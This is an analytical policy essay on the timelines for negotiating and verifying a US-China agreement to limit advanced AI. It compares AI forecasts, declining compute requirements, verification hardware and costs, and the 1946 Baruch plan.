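Suppose we count the time to a US-China limit from the dialogue and incident channel announced in September 2026. The two governments would sign in March 2029 at the pace of the Montreal Protocol, in May 2032 at the pace of the sulphur protocol, and in December 2041 at the pace of the CFE Treaty. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive vary even more widely. The latest date below comes from a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which polls experts and people with good forecasting records. Another estimate comes from METR, a Californian organisation that tests AI systems.

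| Who | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's target** | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| **Dario Amodei of Anthropic, January 2026** | AI that builds its successor by itself | Perhaps one to two years |
| **Independent experts cited by Scher and colleagues** | AI that automates AI research | Medians from 2028 to 2033 |
| **METR's simple model, cited by IFP** | Automation of over 99 per cent of AI research tasks | By 2032 |
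| **Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel** | AI better than nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

The forecasts differ partly because they concern different things. An automated researcher could exist for years before AI surpassed professionals in every desk job. OpenAI's date is also a goal, and companies often miss their goals. But people in similar positions disagree too. At the World Economic Forum, Amodei contrasted his forecast of one to two years with the five to ten expected by Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, and said he would prefer the longer timeline. According to tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Amodei thought an enforceable agreement to slow down to that timeline would be very hard to reach.

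The last stage of AI development might also take less time than a negotiation. In a worked example by the AI Futures Project, it takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses that figure in a model of a US-China pause. A negotiation that began at the first milestone and followed the Montreal timetable would end a year after the second.

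METR's "time horizon" is another way to gauge how much AI could change in 30 months. It measures the length of task that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow about 181-fold in 30 months. If it doubled every seven months, the rate IFP cites, it would grow about twentyfold. At the faster rate, a model that can manage 16-hour tasks today would be able to manage tasks of about 2,900 hours, or nearly a year and a half of full-time work.

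Nobody could currently measure that result. METR considers its readings above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. Its tasks are mostly in software, where a computer can check the answer, and progress there may not carry over to work without a clear right answer. A model with a 180-fold longer horizon also isn't necessarily 180 times as dangerous. IFP reports that Anthropic's tests show progress speeding up with its Mythos models, while independent benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

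### Does waiting make a limit harder to check?

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI while still deciding whether to do so. Barnett works at MIRI, which wants a halt, but the argument also applies to milder limits that depend on knowing what large groups of chips are doing.

A cap on training compute works as long as dangerous models need so many chips that inspectors can find them. Better training methods reduce that number. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a training run needs 50,000 chips today. After 30 months, reaching the same ability in a run of the same length would take about 3,200 chips at the slowest rate, 160 at the tenfold rate IFP gives, and, in theory, only two at the fastest. Meanwhile, smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading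 chips to more places, and developers are learning to train one model across scattered sites.

A cap on training comes too late for a dangerous model that already exists. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run the finished model. The largest open models fit into about a terabyte of storage, so they are easy to copy, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

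Barnett also classifies the obstacles by how hard they would be to reverse. Governments can later admit inspectors they once refused and strengthen weak enforcement, but they can't make researchers everywhere forget a better training method. Governments that spent years building trust might therefore remove the political obstacles while permanent technical ones accumulated. This is the strongest reason to worry about a slow sequence, and it would hold even if every early step succeeded.

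Some of its premises are stronger than others, however. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. Barnett expects new production to remain much easier to track than chips already sold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic, describing chipmaking as beginning to spread beyond a few allied democracies. Governments can influence how concentrated computing power is, for example by encouraging small customers to rent it remotely instead of buying chips.

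Estimates of algorithmic progress vary too widely to show when a compute cap would stop being effective. If algorithms improve threefold a year, inspectors would still have large sites to watch in 2029, but if they improve sixtyfold a year, a cap would be nearly useless by then. Barnett concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance and concludes that governments should act early. That is a good argument for inexpensive precautions but a weaker one for an immediate cap, because the same uncertainty could justify a cap in any year.

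Inspectors' methods could also improve during the wait. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that governments cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute but could do so after five years of serious effort. Their estimate already assumes that algorithms improve rapidly and that developers can train models across scattered sites with little loss. Their scheme would install monitoring hardware in data centres and analyse the results in a jointly verified data centre, without exposing secrets. The scheme would not help if dangerous models could be trained on a few chips in an office. Otherwise, a few years' delay could make limits easier to verify, provided governments used the time to build the equipment.

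### How long would verification take to build?

| Method | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| **Inspectors who count chips, and interviews with staff** | Little preparation, given access |
| **A secure processor fitted to existing chips** | Under two years to design and test one version |
| **Checks on what data centres compute** | Five years of serious effort |
| **Security features built into new chips** | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 years to become widespread |

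The estimate for a secure processor comes from Scher and Thiergart, and the one for new chips from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. If serious work had begun in late 2026, the processor might be ready to install in late 2028, the checks on data centres might be ready in late 2031, and the new chips might be in wide use between 2032 and 2034. So far, by an optimistic count that IFP cites, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of AI verification.

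A limit signed before better verification equipment exists would have to be crude. IFP expects that governments seeking a reliable agreement today would have to carry out large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. Barnett describes a last resort in which each side disconnects its chips and lets the other's inspectors confirm they have no power. This is easy to check, but it stops the chips from running existing models for customers. The limits that governments could verify soonest would therefore be among the most expensive to accept.

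Time would still matter after the signing. In Gan's model, a leading country and a rival six months behind both pause. If the rival secretly resumes, the leader has to notice and respond before the rival catches up. Catching up would take 12 months at first, because the rival had relied on the leader's advances for most of its own progress. But Gan assumes that both countries keep building data centres during the pause and double their computing power every six months, so after two years the rival would need less than six months. As that time shrinks, each side has to pay for more monitoring to deter cheating, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

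In the model, halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to nearly 32 months, while doubling the cost would prevent any agreement. Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and governments could change the result by limiting the growth of data centres. But Plan A's pause is meant to last five years while its data centres keep growing, so it would need either much cheaper monitoring or another way to lengthen the response time.

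### How could governments save time?

Engineers can develop ways to verify an agreement while diplomats negotiate it. IFP wants the US government to fund several verification methods at once, since nobody knows which will succeed. It also proposes a contest in which teams receive small groups of chips, sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. The contest could expose weaknesses in the verification equipment years before a treaty relied on it. IFP would like other governments to join or at least observe the research, but it considers a quick start more important. This could cause delays later if Chinese officials distrusted equipment developed without them and insisted on repeating the work.

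Governments could also write the treaty text in advance. Scher and colleagues offer their draft partly to give leaders something to negotiate from if they become alarmed. The Syrian case supports this approach, since the two powers could build on a treaty that already defined the banned chemicals and the inspectors' powers. A prepared text saves months of drafting but does not make governments want a treaty any sooner. Beijing would also see a draft written by Americans as an American proposal, so it might be better for experts from both countries to write one together in unofficial meetings.

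The parties could also agree now on duties that take effect only when AI reaches a certain point. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require strict oversight of development above a compute threshold, with audits of models, security and company governance. IFP suggests triggers based on ability, such as an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. A developer can calculate a training run's compute before starting it, but can only confirm what a model can do after training it, when a dangerous model may already exist. A compute trigger therefore gives earlier warning, though the parties would have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improved.

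Finally, governments could skip the early stages and begin with a deal to avoid a race to superintelligence, as the United States and China do in Plan A. This would save the most time if both leaders were already alarmed, but if only one were, the other could refuse.

### The case against haste

The United States tried to skip the early stages in June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the new UN commission on atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mines, and would have broad inspection rights. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

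Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which governments would ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and discuss controls afterwards. The United States would not give up its bombs before inspections began, and the Soviet Union would not open its territory while only the Americans had bombs. In December the commission approved the substance of Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it stalled in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

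The failure is weak evidence that smaller steps would have worked. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and a hotline or an exchange of visits would hardly have stopped it. But the American officials who thought time was short were right, and their urgency still did not produce an agreement. China could raise the same objection to a cap on AI proposed while the United States leads, because it would have to admit inspectors and accept a limit while it was behind.

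Haste could also produce a bad limit. IFP worries that if the risks start to appear, public alarm will lead to poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. If the 2050 median is more accurate, a strict cap signed in 2027 could hold back useful systems for two decades before the danger it was meant to prevent arrives. And if Gan's model is even roughly right about costs, a treaty that relied on expensive, untested monitoring might fail, while one signed a few years later with cheaper equipment would last.

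Most of what Barnett recommends for now avoids these drawbacks. Governments would track chips, fund research on monitoring and tell one another where their large data centres are, without yet having to stop anyone from training a model.
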